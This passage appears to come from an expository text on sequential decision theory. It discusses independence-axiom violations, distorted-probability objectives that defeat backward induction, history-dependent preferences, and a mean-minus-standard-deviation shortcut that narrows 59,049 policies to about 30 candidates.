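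The agent in one of their examples still violates the full axiom. It ranks any lottery without a risk of disaster above any lottery with one. It compares safe lotteries by expected utility and risky ones only by the chance of disaster. It may prefer $100 to $50, but mixing both with the same chance of disaster makes it indifferent between them. It also violates continuity, because it won't accept any chance of disaster, however small, for a larger prize. The theorem doesn't cover the agent that turned down the free ticket, because mixing both options with the same chance of nothing made that agent strictly prefer the one it had ranked lower.

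*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) considers agents that receive a bonus for acting unpredictably, and applies independence only to lotteries that select a fixed plan before the agent acts. Whether the bonus violates independence or follows from the axioms depends on whether independence is restricted in this way. The same distinction mattered in the forgetful driver's case.

For other rules, *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) starts from the general problem, where the agent has to evaluate the whole distribution of histories under every policy. It then looks for structure that allows a step-by-step solution. The squared weights lack that structure. They belong to a family of averages with distorted probabilities, and *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports a proof that the standard method of working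 backwards can't find optimal policies for this family.

An agent can sometimes still work backwards if it remembers more. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* describes adding the total reward so far to the agent's description of its situation, which helps with rules based on the average of the worst results. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on a summary of the past. If one plan is at least as good as another after every possible next event, given the updated summary, it must be at least as good now. The agent can then work backwards through combinations of situation and summary, though it has more of them to consider.

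Another approach is to discard bad options early without settling on a single action in each branch. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) sets out conditions under which this is safe. One condition is that removing non-optimal options must never change which of the remaining options are optimal.

A shortcut of this kind works for the mean minus half the standard deviation. This score depends only on the average payoff and the average squared payoff, each of which is a sum over branches. The best policy always maximises some weighted combination of these two averages, and for any given weights the agent can choose its actions branch by branch. In the problem with ten observations and three actions, varying the weights produces at most 30 candidate policies, apart from ties, so the agent can find the best policy without scoring all 59,049.
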